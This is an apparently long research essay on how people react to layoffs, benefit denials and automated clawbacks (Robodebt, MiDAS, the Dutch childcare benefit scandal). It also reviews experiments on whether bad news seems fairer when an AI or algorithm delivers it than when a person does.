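Brockner, Konovsky and colleagues (1994), in *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors*, tested whether survivors, the employees who keep their jobs in a layoff, react as the laid-off do. They ran separate studies of people who had lost their jobs, people working out their notice, and survivors. All three showed the usual interaction, in which a worse outcome does more damage when people think the procedure was unfair. Any resentment among survivors cannot simply be disappointment at losing a job, but it could still be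 fear, since an arbitrary layoff leaves them unsure whether they will keep their jobs in the next one.

When layoffs are handled unfairly, managers who keep their jobs may manage their staff less well. *Procedural fairness, managers' self-esteem, and managerial behaviors following layoff* reports two studies. In the first, unfair layoff procedures were associated with lower self-esteem, more so among managers than among other staff, because the managers were more committed to the organization. In the second, managers who thought the procedures less fair were less likely to say they were doing what good managers do in times of change, and lower self-esteem accounted for the link. The second study relied on managers' descriptions of their own behaviour, which were not checked with the people who worked for them.

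This is compatible with the finding that a fair procedure can make a bad outcome hurt self-esteem more, because survivors had the good outcome. Someone who keeps a job under a fair ranking can take credit for it, but an unfair procedure takes that credit away because the survivor may only have been lucky.

Richter, Koenig and Schieren, who ran experiments on the dismissal meeting itself, observe that this research established that fairness helps both groups but left it rather unclear what an employer should do to be fair. Surveys of how fair people thought a layoff was cannot easily answer that, because they do not separate the effects of the employer's different actions on people's opinions.

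### What eight hours of training did for nurses' sleep

The strongest evidence that better handling improves health comes from people who kept their jobs. *Pay Cuts Lead To Worker Insomnia, But Supervisor Training Helps* (2006), from Ohio State University, describes a study by Jerald Greenberg, who had run the earlier study of theft and pay cuts. A health care company in the north-eastern United States planned to move its nurses from hourly pay with overtime to a fixed salary for the same hours, which would cut their pay by about 10 percent. The company introduced the change at two hospitals first, leaving two others for comparison, and 467 nurses across the four took part.

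The nurses filled in questionnaires about insomnia for four weeks before they heard about the cut and for four weeks after. At the two hospitals with the cut, the average insomnia score rose from about 3 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Greenberg then trained the supervisors at one of those hospitals, and at one of the two without a cut, in two four-hour sessions on consecutive days. He taught them to be polite and respectful, offer emotional support, avoid intimidation, explain decisions fully and accurately, and be available when a nurse wanted to talk.

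Over the next four weeks, insomnia dropped steeply among nurses whose pay was cut and whose supervisors had the training, but only slightly among those whose supervisors hadn't. Six months later, the first group slept almost as well as nurses whose pay had never changed, while the second still slept much worse than everyone else. The pay cut remained in force throughout, so the improvement didn't come from getting the money back.

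That is a striking result for eight hours of training, but the study has the same weakness as the factory study. Each combination of pay cut and training occurred at only one hospital, so a new head of nursing or a change of shifts at one of them could have produced part of the difference. The nurses also reported their own sleep, and those who had come to like their supervisors may have described it more favorably.

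We can't learn much about layoffs from this sample either. The trained supervisors had six months of ordinary working days in which to explain, listen and make up for earlier coldness. A laid-off worker often gets a single conversation, after which nobody at the company has any reason to call back. Greenberg suspected that training supervisors before the bad news would work even better, which would suit a layoff, but he had not yet tested this when he spoke about the results.

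An AI system could probably copy parts of what Greenberg taught. It is polite, available at any hour, and able to give a full and accurate account if it has the facts. His study design cannot separate the effect of those parts from that of the emotional support, so it does not show whether they would have been enough on their own.

### Unfairness at work and illness over the years

A larger body of research follows employees for months or years to see whether those who think their workplace is unfair become ill more often. The introduction to *Organizational injustice and sickness absence* (2023) surveys this work. These studies have linked low justice to later stress, depressive symptoms, sleeping problems, emotional exhaustion, pain and poorer self-rated health. Several have also linked it to sickness absence. In a Finnish study, both procedural justice and the way superiors treated people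 were associated with later absence. In another study, older workers who reported more procedural justice took less doctor-certified sick leave.

Absence from work is useful evidence because employers and insurers record it, so it doesn't depend on the same person rating both her boss and her own health in one sitting. It is an imperfect measure of health because people also stay away when they are fed up, and short absences in particular are associated with low motivation. Counting only absences certified by a doctor partly addresses this problem.

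Studies that collect all their answers at once provide weaker evidence. *Organizational Justice and Health* surveyed hospital workers at their routine occupational health check. Those who thought the hospital fairer reported less stress, which was in turn associated with better mental health. Their odds of having taken sick leave for back pain in the past year were also slightly lower (an odds ratio of 0.96). Stress was more closely tied to distributive justice than to the other three kinds. As in much of the research on trust, the same people gave all the answers at the same time, so low mood alone could produce the pattern.

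Following people over time helps with that problem, because researchers can account for how healthy each person was at the start. It doesn't solve the other problem, which is that unfair workplaces are often bad in other ways. They may also have heavier workloads, lower pay and less secure jobs, all of which can make people ill. Very few employers would let researchers randomly assign staff to years of unfair management, so some of this doubt is likely to remain.

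The length of exposure also differs. An employee who thinks her workplace unjust lives with it every day, while the dispatcher's group call lasted perhaps ten minutes. Any lasting effect on the dispatcher would have to come from what she goes on thinking about the call, such as whether she still wonders, a year later, why the company chose her.

### Layoffs by email

Journalists have described many recent layoffs in which nobody spoke to the person losing their job. The Irish Times column *The brutal and unacceptable truth about lay-offs in today's working world* (2025) describes a worker who read in bed that their job was being cut. The worker's company password had stopped working, so they could not look up the client who was due a call that morning. Their manager learned he had been laid off when his badge failed to open the office door.

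Large companies plan layoff days to the minute. According to ASIS International's *Mass corporate layoffs*, the retailer Target cut 1,800 corporate posts in the autumn of 2025, about 1,000 of them through layoffs. It emailed the people affected at 8 a.m. and told them to join an audio call at 9 a.m. The sound failed for some of them, so Target sent another email to apologize and confirm that they had lost their jobs. At 9:17 it wrote to everyone else.

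These accounts show what such layoffs are like for particular people, but not how common they are. The careers company Zety surveyed 1,000 laid-off workers. BenefitsPRO's *57% of US layoffs now via email or phone, study finds* (2025) reports that 29 percent learned by email, 28 percent by phone and 30 percent face to face, while 2 percent first found out when they lost access to company systems. The headline's 57 percent combines emails with phone calls, although only a call lets the person ask questions. Zety also says that impersonal layoffs significantly erode trust, which may be true, but a count of how people heard the news does not establish it.

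The largest recent case with any health figures is the US government's dismissal of more than 25,000 probationary employees in 2025. Probationary employees are mostly in their first or second year and have weaker protection. Riddle's *Mental health issues ripple through the federal workforce with firings* (2025) reported at the time that many had received little explanation. Nonprofit Quarterly's *One year after unlawful federal firings, a new survey documents the damage* describes a worker at the National Institutes of Health who lost her job despite excellent reviews, returned after a court order, went on administrative leave and then lost the job again. Agencies gave "performance" as the reason, although the vast majority of those dismissed had no record of performance problems, according to Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not 'moved on,' survey shows* (2026).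 By the standards of informational justice, giving a false reason is worse than giving none, because the false reason still affects the worker at the next job interview.

About 95 percent of respondents to a survey by 27UNIHTED, a network of former National Institutes of Health staff, said they had continuing mental health difficulties, such as depression or disrupted sleep, according to Federal News Network. In the network's *Mental Health and Economic Impacts Dashboard and Report*, the most common symptom in the first six months was feeling "down, depressed, or hopeless", which almost 300 people reported.

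The 95 percent describes the people who answered the survey, not all 25,000. People who are still suffering have more reason to answer a survey about suffering, and the organizers did not verify who the respondents were. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had lost similar jobs with proper notice and a true reason. 27UNIHTED's *Personal Impacts Dashboard and Report* shows that 49 percent of respondents were earning significantly less than their federal salary and another 19 percent were earning less, and lower pay could cause poor sleep on its own.

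A broader survey, which Federal News Network ran in June 2025 and described in *A never-ending nightmare*, has similar limits. It drew 3,647 responses from current and former federal employees who chose to take part. Many reported insomnia, panic about coming layoffs, or seeking therapy for the first time. Some still had their jobs, so they were partly describing the effect of waiting to find out whether they would be laid off.

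## What do benefit denials and automated clawbacks do to people?

The federal employees who lost their jobs in 2025 could apply to other employers, but someone refused a disability benefit usually has no other agency that pays it, and may need the money for next month's rent. The agency also has powers that no employer has. It can demand back money that it paid years ago (a clawback), take the person's tax refund, and in some places declare that they committed fraud and fine them before any court has seen the case. Lind and Tyler argued that people read their treatment by an authority as evidence of their standing. If so, people should care a good deal about how the agency treats them, because leaving a country is much harder than leaving an employer.

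Claimants also bear what the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call administrative burden, which includes the effort of learning the rules and collecting forms and proof, as well as the stress and stigma of the process. They bear it even when their claims succeed. An agency can add to this burden by shifting its own work onto claimants. If officials stop asking employers to confirm wages, for example, claimants have to find their old payslips instead. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all ran systems that left people to disprove a suspicion in this way.

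### Reassessment

Between 2010 and 2013, the British government reassessed 1.03 million people in England who already received the main out-of-work disability benefit. The government wanted to cut £18 billion from the welfare budget. Health professionals scored the recipients on a checklist of what they could do, called the Work Capability Assessment. *Only Making Things Worse*, a study of people with mental illness who wrongly lost the benefit, points out that the government had already approved these people's claims.

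In *'First, do no harm'*, Barr, Taylor-Robinson and colleagues (2015) tracked 149 local authority areas where benefit reassessment proceeded at different speeds. They tested whether mental health worsened more where officials had reassessed more people, after adjusting for unemployment, wages, council spending and earlier trends. For every 10,000 people reassessed, they estimated 6 additional suicides (confidence interval 2 to 9), 2,700 additional cases of self-reported mental health problems (548 to 4,840) and 7,020 additional antidepressant items prescribed. Across England, that came to about 590 additional suicides, or 5 percent of all suicides.

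They also looked for effects where none should exist. Reassessment did not predict suicides among people over 65, who were exempt, or heart conditions among people of working age, so a general decline in the poorer areas is a less likely explanation. But the study compares areas, so it cannot show that the people who became ill were the ones reassessed. *Personal independence payments among people who access mental health services* makes this objection and concludes that only individual records could settle whether the link is causal. The size of the mental health estimate is another reason for caution, since it implies 27 new cases for every 100 people reassessed, many of whom were already ill.

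Even if the estimates are right, they do not separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of losing the benefit. They combine people who lost their benefit with people who kept it after months of worry. Barr and colleagues name both the stress of the assessment and the loss of income as possible causes.

Universal Credit, which replaced six British benefits from 2013, raises the same difficulty. *Effects on mental health of a UK welfare reform, Universal Credit* (Wickham, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) followed 52,187 people and compared unemployed people, who moved to the new benefit as it reached their area, with everyone else. The share of unemployed people in psychological distress rose by 6.57 percentage points relative to the comparison group (1.69 to 11.42). This study has data on individuals, and distress had followed parallel trends in the two groups before the reform. However,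 the reform put claims online, paid people monthly in arrears, tightened the conditions and cut some payments, all at once, so the result can't show which of these changes did the harm.

### Waiting

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to isolating one part of procedure, the wait for a decision. It examines how time out of work affects the later employment of people who apply for American disability insurance. Applicants have to stay largely out of work while they wait, because substantial earnings would defeat the claim. The agency assigns them at random to faster or slower examiners, so, the paper explains, a difference in later employment between the two groups must come from the wait and not from how ill the applicants were.

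Longer waits reduced employment and earnings for several years after the application, mostly among people who were awarded benefits. Autor and colleagues also report that applicants whom the agency first refused spent an average of more than 15 additional months appealing. They estimated that the delay and the effect of receiving benefits together reduced later employment among borderline applicants by twice as much as earlier research had suggested. They did not measure how the wait affected people's health or their opinion of the agency.

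Software that grants valid claims in a day would spare people months of enforced idleness, which is a good argument for automation. It saves much less time when it refuses a valid claim, even if it does so in a day, because the claimant may then spend more than a year getting the refusal reversed.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income benefit recipients had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered longer periods. The system divided the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and, where the average exceeded the income a person had reported, inferred that they had under-reported.

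A hypothetical student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 over the whole tax year. The robodebt system spreads that sum evenly over 26 fortnights, so it credits her with $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing and treats the resulting $13,000 as income she concealed. *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that averaging suits people with steady full-time jobs but misstates the income of many others, especially students.

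The recipient then had to prove the average wrong. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could require employers to supply records. According to the inquiry's findings, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the new scheme gave people a gross income figure and left them to contradict it, for periods as far back as five years. Nobody had told them at the time to keep their payslips. If they failed, the department raised the debt and could automatically add a 10 percent penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, did not include a phone number.

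The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million of it from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. Some of the 433,000 did owe money. When officials recalculated some debts properly, the new figure was at least as much as the government had already collected. But the government had no legal basis for the sum it demanded from any of them.

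The government had several warnings of the problem. A pilot suggested that 60 percent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but managers were tracking completed reviews and savings. A long-serving employee warned that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department kept using it.

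Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the latest official investigation, found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. It cleared four other people. The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

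The royal commission on Robodebt found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and had made many people feel like criminals. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed a debt from them. The Federal Court refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the 2026 settlement lets people who were close to the dead claim for psychiatric illness. These findings rest on documents and testimony, which can establish what happened to particular people but not how much of the suffering came from the accusation rather than the money, or how far trust in the government fell.

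The Robodebt settlement provides $475 million in compensation, on top of $112 million in 2021. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its share. Under the simplest option, people from whom the government collected money can get $1,750 without further evidence. Those who never repaid anything can get $1,000, but have to show that the debt harmed them. The Department of Social Services expects the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*), and the court expects the last in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

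### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) describes software that looked for mismatches between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed, then sent the person a questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic notices had 10 days to reply, and people who received paper notices had 14. If someone did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency.

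Replying didn't necessarily help, because some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the person also said they had not meant to give false information. The software could not determine intent, which is the difference between fraud and a mistake. Much like Robodebt, the agency also had a rule for spreading earnings evenly over time when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

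The agency also notified people poorly. MiDAS looked back six years, so it sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, according to an earlier opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected fraud or warn that it would treat a failure to respond as fraud. A consulting firm had advised the agency to make the form clearer, and had also recommended changing a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. After finding fraud, the agency sent people two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither explained why it thought they had lied on purpose.

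The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency demanded that one woman repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380. She said she discovered the full amount on her credit report when she was considering bankruptcy, though she admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. MiDAS took $5,983.71 from the wages and tax refunds of another woman, who had moved house and said she learned of the accusation only afterwards. She accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly, but said it was a mistake.

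Estimates of how often MiDAS was wrong depend on which cases they cover. The usual figure is 93 percent, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that it applies to findings no human had reviewed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers another pool of about 28,000 cases and reports that the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had rechecked that year. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions. Staff did decide some of the cases, but they used the same rules as the software, so they had little chance of catching its mistakes.

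Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud using an automated system, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some lost homes or cars, went bankrupt, or could no longer rent a flat because of their credit record. A fraud record also made it harder for them to find work, which the benefit was meant to help them do. The $20 million settlement went to about 3,000 of them, almost nine years after the lawsuit began.

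*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, recounts how the automated decisions ended. Staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had it switched off in August 2015. The next month, the U.S. Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, and that people must be able to answer the allegation first. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit.

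### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch case combined the most sophisticated software of the three with an unusually harsh rule. The tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and settled the account afterwards. Parents had to show they had paid their own share of the cost. If part of the proof was missing, the authority withdrew the whole benefit for the period, so a gap of a few hundred euros in the paperwork could produce a debt of tens of thousands. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan.

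From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials received no information about why a score was high. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also selected some parents without the model. In the case that first exposed the scandal, they stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used.

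Parents often could not find out which document was missing or what they were suspected of. Some who later obtained their files received pages that officials had blacked out almost entirely. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost homes, jobs or marriages. Courts had placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, although that count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

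*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, concluded that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed these families. The government resigned the following month. The model selected which people officials checked, but the checks ruined families because of the all-or-nothing rule, which officials applied and judges upheld until 2019.

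### Simple software and newer software

Measured against Leventhal's six rules for a fair procedure, the three systems failed in similar places.

| Rule | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Kept: one formula for everybody, including people it did not fit | Mostly kept: staff and software used the same rules | Broken: non-Dutch parents were likelier to face checks |
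| Freedom from bias | Doubtful: managers judged the scheme by its savings | Doubtful: the answer options steered people towards fraud | Broken: nationality raised the risk score |
| Accuracy | Broken: the system treated an average as real income | Broken: silence counted as intent to deceive | Broken: one missing receipt could cancel the whole benefit |
| Correctability | Broken: staff could not check results against evidence on file | Broken: some people heard of the finding after the appeal deadline | Broken: judges upheld full repayment for years |
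| Representation of those affected | Broken: designers gave little thought to recipients | Broken: the form did not tell people what they stood accused of | Broken: parents could not learn what proof was missing |
| Ethical standards | Broken: officials misled the Ombudsman | Broken: the agency fined people without investigating | Broken: the authority kept a secret list of suspected fraudsters |

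Robodebt used division and subtraction. MiDAS used a set of if-then rules and was, in the district court's words, "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Only the Dutch authority used machine learning, and only to pick cases. These scandals are therefore evidence about what agencies do with automation, not about how modern AI systems decide claims. An agency that buys a better model could still make most of the same harmful decisions, such as treating silence as guilt or starting to collect before the person has answered.

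Better software would help with some of these problems. A current language model could read a payslip, notice that the employer's dates did not match the benefit period, and ask about it in plain words. It could also have written a far clearer letter than MiDAS did. But an outsider with a calculator could show why Robodebt was wrong, because its rule could be stated in one sentence. A caseworker who relies on a model that nobody can inspect would be in the same position as the Dutch officials, who had a score with no reasons attached. Gilman argues in a Harvard law journal article that vendors profit from promised savings that never arrive, which gives them little reason to look for such errors.

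The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, offer a clear way to seek review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that agencies not collect a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it. This may matter more than the other recommendations to people who live on benefits. Under that rule, the error would still have frightened the student wrongly assigned $13,000 of income, but she would have kept her tax refund while she looked for her payslips.

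## Do people find bad news less fair when AI decided it?

The people Robodebt and MiDAS accused had good reason to think the process unfair, but their cases can't show whether the same accusation would have seemed fairer coming from an official. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly about jobs, by giving two groups the same decision and telling one that a person made it and the other that software did. On average, people rate a decision as somewhat less fair when they think software made it. But that average covers good news as well as bad, and in several experiments that separate the two, people took bad news from software as well as they took it from a person, or better.

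### Being reduced to a number

Google's personnel analysts once proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion decisions. The company's engineers rejected the idea, even though management could show that the algorithms were as accurate as the existing method and more efficient. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, think such reactions come from an objection they call reductionism. People suspect that software turns qualities such as leadership into numbers, or leaves them out, and ignores the circumstances behind the numbers. Under Leventhal's rules this is a complaint about accuracy, and people can make it while accepting that software is consistent and impartial.

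In their first experiment, 199 American adults read a short description of a company that was laying off or promoting half its workforce. Either an algorithm or the division managers chose the workers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the decision's fairness 4.21 when the algorithm chose and 4.92 when the managers did, a standardized difference of 0.50. They believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers but paid less attention to qualitative ones, and the second belief accounted for part of the gap in fairness. The gap was not significantly larger for layoffs than for promotions, but with only about 50 people in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

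The next experiment found a weaker reaction, even though its participants had more to lose. Newman and colleagues emailed the staff of a large private university, who knew that personnel practices were about to change, and described a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The 1,654 people who completed the survey rated its fairness at 3.35 if an "HR algorithm" ran it and 3.52 if an "HR team" did, a standardized difference of 0.11. Both averages were below the middle of the scale. Commitment to the university was also slightly lower with the algorithm (0.16). The criteria mattered a little more than whether an algorithm or a team applied them. Staff thought the process was less fair when it emphasized hours and profitability than when it emphasized leadership and attitude, and this was true for both the algorithm and the team.

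Giving people more detail did not remove the objection. In another experiment, 197 students read about an annual review that drew on sales, customer surveys, overtime and a video in which employees could put their results in context. They still rated the review less fair when an algorithm was the judge (0.39), and they were much more inclined to think it would reduce them to a number (0.75).

When participants read about a company's annual bonuses, they thought a process led by an algorithm was less fair than one led by people (0.47). Letting the human resources team adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10 percent made little difference. Participants objected less when the team decided and consulting the algorithm was optional.

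The suspicion would be correct in the dispatcher's case, because the ranking left out the reason for her absences. But these participants were reacting to the idea of an algorithm, and the studies ran before most people had talked to a chatbot. A current system could read a doctor's letter and discount the nine weeks. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that software may be able to weigh context even when people assume it can't.

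CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* describes three experiments with similar results, run by researchers in Hong Kong and Macau. Nearly 700 people imagined that either an AI system or a manager was deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance. With AI, they felt more like a component of the organization than a person. They reported less commitment and a stronger wish to leave, and were more inclined to retaliate, for instance by warning others not to work there. The reaction was stronger when the imagined company had a cooperative, family-like culture and weaker when it cared mainly about results. People may judge the AI against the treatment they had come to expect, in which case drivers at a depot that already ranks them by parcels per hour would react less strongly.

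### The average effect

The broadest evidence comes from *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026), which combined 73 samples, with 24,578 people, from studies comparing reactions to algorithmic and human decisions. The detailed figures below are from Moritz's doctoral thesis, *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions* (2025), which includes the analysis. A minus sign means that people reacted less favourably to the algorithm, except in the last row, where a plus sign means this.

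| Reaction | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | As a standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reactions together | 73 | −.13 | −.16 to −.09 | −0.26 |
| Fairness overall | 33 | −.13 | −.21 to −.05 | −0.26 |
| Procedural justice | 26 | −.14 | −.20 to −.07 | −0.28 |
| Interpersonal and informational justice | 12 | −.21 | −.32 to −.11 | −0.43 |
| Trust | 21 | −.20 | −.31 to −.09 | −0.41 |
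| Negative feelings | 16 | +.08 | −.02 to +.18 | +0.16 |

The effects are small to medium. People doubt software's procedure less than they doubt that it will treat them with respect or explain its decisions. Negative feelings were not clearly stronger until the researchers removed an outlying result.

The effect was larger when the algorithm decided alone (an average correlation of −.16) than when it only assisted a person (−.04, which is indistinguishable from zero). It was also larger among people who simply received the algorithm's decision (−.14) than among people who worked with the system (−.04). The effect did not differ significantly between decisions with a high impact on the person (−.14) and a low impact (−.10), or by whether the system was called "AI", an "algorithm" or "automation".

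The true effects also varied widely around the average of −.13, with an estimated standard deviation of about .23 within and between studies. If they follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of them would favour the algorithm, so it isn't surprising that some good experiments find the reverse of the average. The meta-analysis can't show when this happens for adverse decisions, because Moritz and colleagues did not compare good news with bad.

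### When people know they have lost

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, compared reactions to AI and human decisions in six experiments with 2,794 people. In the first two, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled it. When participants lost, they rated the AI as fairer than the manager, by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale among 177 students in Asia and by 0.53 among 421 American adults. When they won, they rated the manager slightly higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

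In the next scenario, a driver at a transport company causes an accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and either an AI or a human imposes no penalty, a three-month suspension or immediate dismissal. Participants rated the AI as fairer than the human only when the driver was dismissed. The researchers repeated the experiment with 638 people outside the United States, mostly in Europe and Africa, and found the same result. Participants who thought the decider was fairer were also more willing to accept the decision and to stay committed to the company.

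Choi and Chao also tested reactions to a real but minor setback. They asked 218 students to click on dots that appeared on a screen, then told all of them after the practice round that they had not done well enough and must complete five more. Students who believed an AI had judged them rated the judge as fairer than did students who believed a research assistant had. Those who gave higher fairness ratings also tended to score better in the final round. The researchers attribute the difference in perceived fairness to a belief that AI has no emotions and so can't hold anything against anyone.

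This advantage disappeared when Choi and Chao reminded participants that AI can reproduce human biases. People then reacted to bad news the same way whether a human or an AI had made the decision. People who remember Robodebt may already be aware of the problem without a reminder. In their summary for managers, Chao and Choi warn that the main danger is "not rebellion, but resignation", and say that people are far less inclined to appeal against an AI. That goes beyond what they measured with working adults, who rated how acceptable an imagined decision was and could not appeal it.

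Customers show a similar pattern. *Bad News?*, by Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, found that people respond better to a worse-than-expected offer, such as a return taxi fare at three times the price, when it comes from an AI agent. They are more likely to buy, more satisfied and more willing to use the company again. When the offer is better than expected, they prefer to get it from a person. This is because customers don't see a machine as having greedy or kind intentions. Making an AI agent look more human weakens the effect because people then attribute intentions to it, so customers might blame a chatbot with a name and a warm manner more than a plain one.

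Garvey and colleagues advise companies to let AI deliver rejections and cancellations, but they also ask whether it is right to bypass customers' resistance this way. Unlike a customer, who can refuse the fare, the dispatcher has no way to refuse the layoff.

Experiments on loan and membership applications, described by Rotterdam School of Management, suggest that people react worse to software's decisions mainly when the news is good. Successful applicants were less pleased when an algorithm had accepted them, because they found it harder to take the credit. Rejected applicants cared less about whether an algorithm or a person had turned them down.

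In a laboratory experiment, Corgnet (2023), *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals*, had either an algorithm or a human boss choose which of two workers to dismiss. Dismissed workers reacted more negatively when the human decided, and spite made the reaction worse. GREDEG (2025), a French economics research group, reports in an announcement of a later talk that Corgnet found a similar "taming" effect in bargaining, and that the talk would also cover the effect's limits.

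### Lower pay without complaint

Perhaps the most troubling result is from Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They paid 382 experienced players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in the game in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager graded each worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was either a skilled player or an AI system that followed rules based on how far the worker had got through the task.

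The AI paid workers an average of 18 cents a round, about 40 percent less than the 29 cents human managers paid. Yet workers under the AI rated their treatment as just as fair, and their motivation did not drop. Workers who got a lower grade than they would have given themselves felt unfairly treated under human managers, but less so under the AI. Dong and colleagues conclude that software that appears impartial could allow "silent exploitation", because it suppresses the anger that normally restrains employers.

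The figures also allow a less alarming reading. Before starting, 61 percent of workers rated themselves intermediate and 31 percent advanced. The AI graded 88 percent of attempts as intermediate, while the human managers graded 46 percent as advanced. The managers were generous, and many workers graded by the AI got roughly the grade they would have given themselves. These workers also had no way to know that a human would have paid them more, so they could hardly resent it.

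A second AI system, trained on crowdworkers' opinions of gameplay videos, graded 47 percent of attempts as beginner's work and paid 11 cents a round. Workers thought it less fair, and their motivation dropped. Dong and colleagues can't tell whether the size of the pay cut or the way the system graded caused this, but the result shows that workers don't accept whatever a machine decides. Being graded far below their own estimates may have been enough to make them object. The benefit claimant has even stronger grounds to object, since he knows that the wages in his file aren't his.

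### The same decision under two names

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested whether it matters who makes a decision that people have to live with. In 39 courses at a German university, 329 students ranked the topics they wanted for presentations and projects. In some courses, chosen at random, the lecturer said that an AI would allocate the topics, and in the others that the lecturer would do it, then paused for two or three minutes to make this believable. In fact, the same simple matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course.

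Students rated the allocation as about equally fair either way. Esch and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, and found that the fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the decider made no difference as if it did. The data on trust, satisfaction and outrage also favoured no difference. How much students liked their topic was by far the strongest predictor of everything the researchers measured. This is partly to be expected, because students rated the topic and the process in the same survey, and someone annoyed about one will probably mark down the other.

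There was one hint of a difference in trust. When lecturers said nothing about the fairness of the process, trust averaged 4.13 out of 5 for the lecturer and 3.72 for the AI, but the averages were nearly equal when lecturers assured students that the process was fair. The test for this pattern was inconclusive, so it may be noise.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | The bad news | The human alternative | Real or imagined | Reaction to software |
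|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues, first experiment | A company lays off half its staff | Division managers | Imagined | Less fair |
| Choi and Chao, workplace scenarios | Losing credit, a bonus or a job | A manager ruling on one case | Imagined | Fairer |
| Corgnet | Dismissal from a laboratory job | A boss free to choose either worker | Real, in a laboratory | Less negative |
| Dong and colleagues | A low grade and low pay | A skilled player | Real, for cents | Equally fair from one system, less fair from a harsher one |
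| Esch and colleagues | An unwanted course topic | The lecturer | Real, in a course | No difference |

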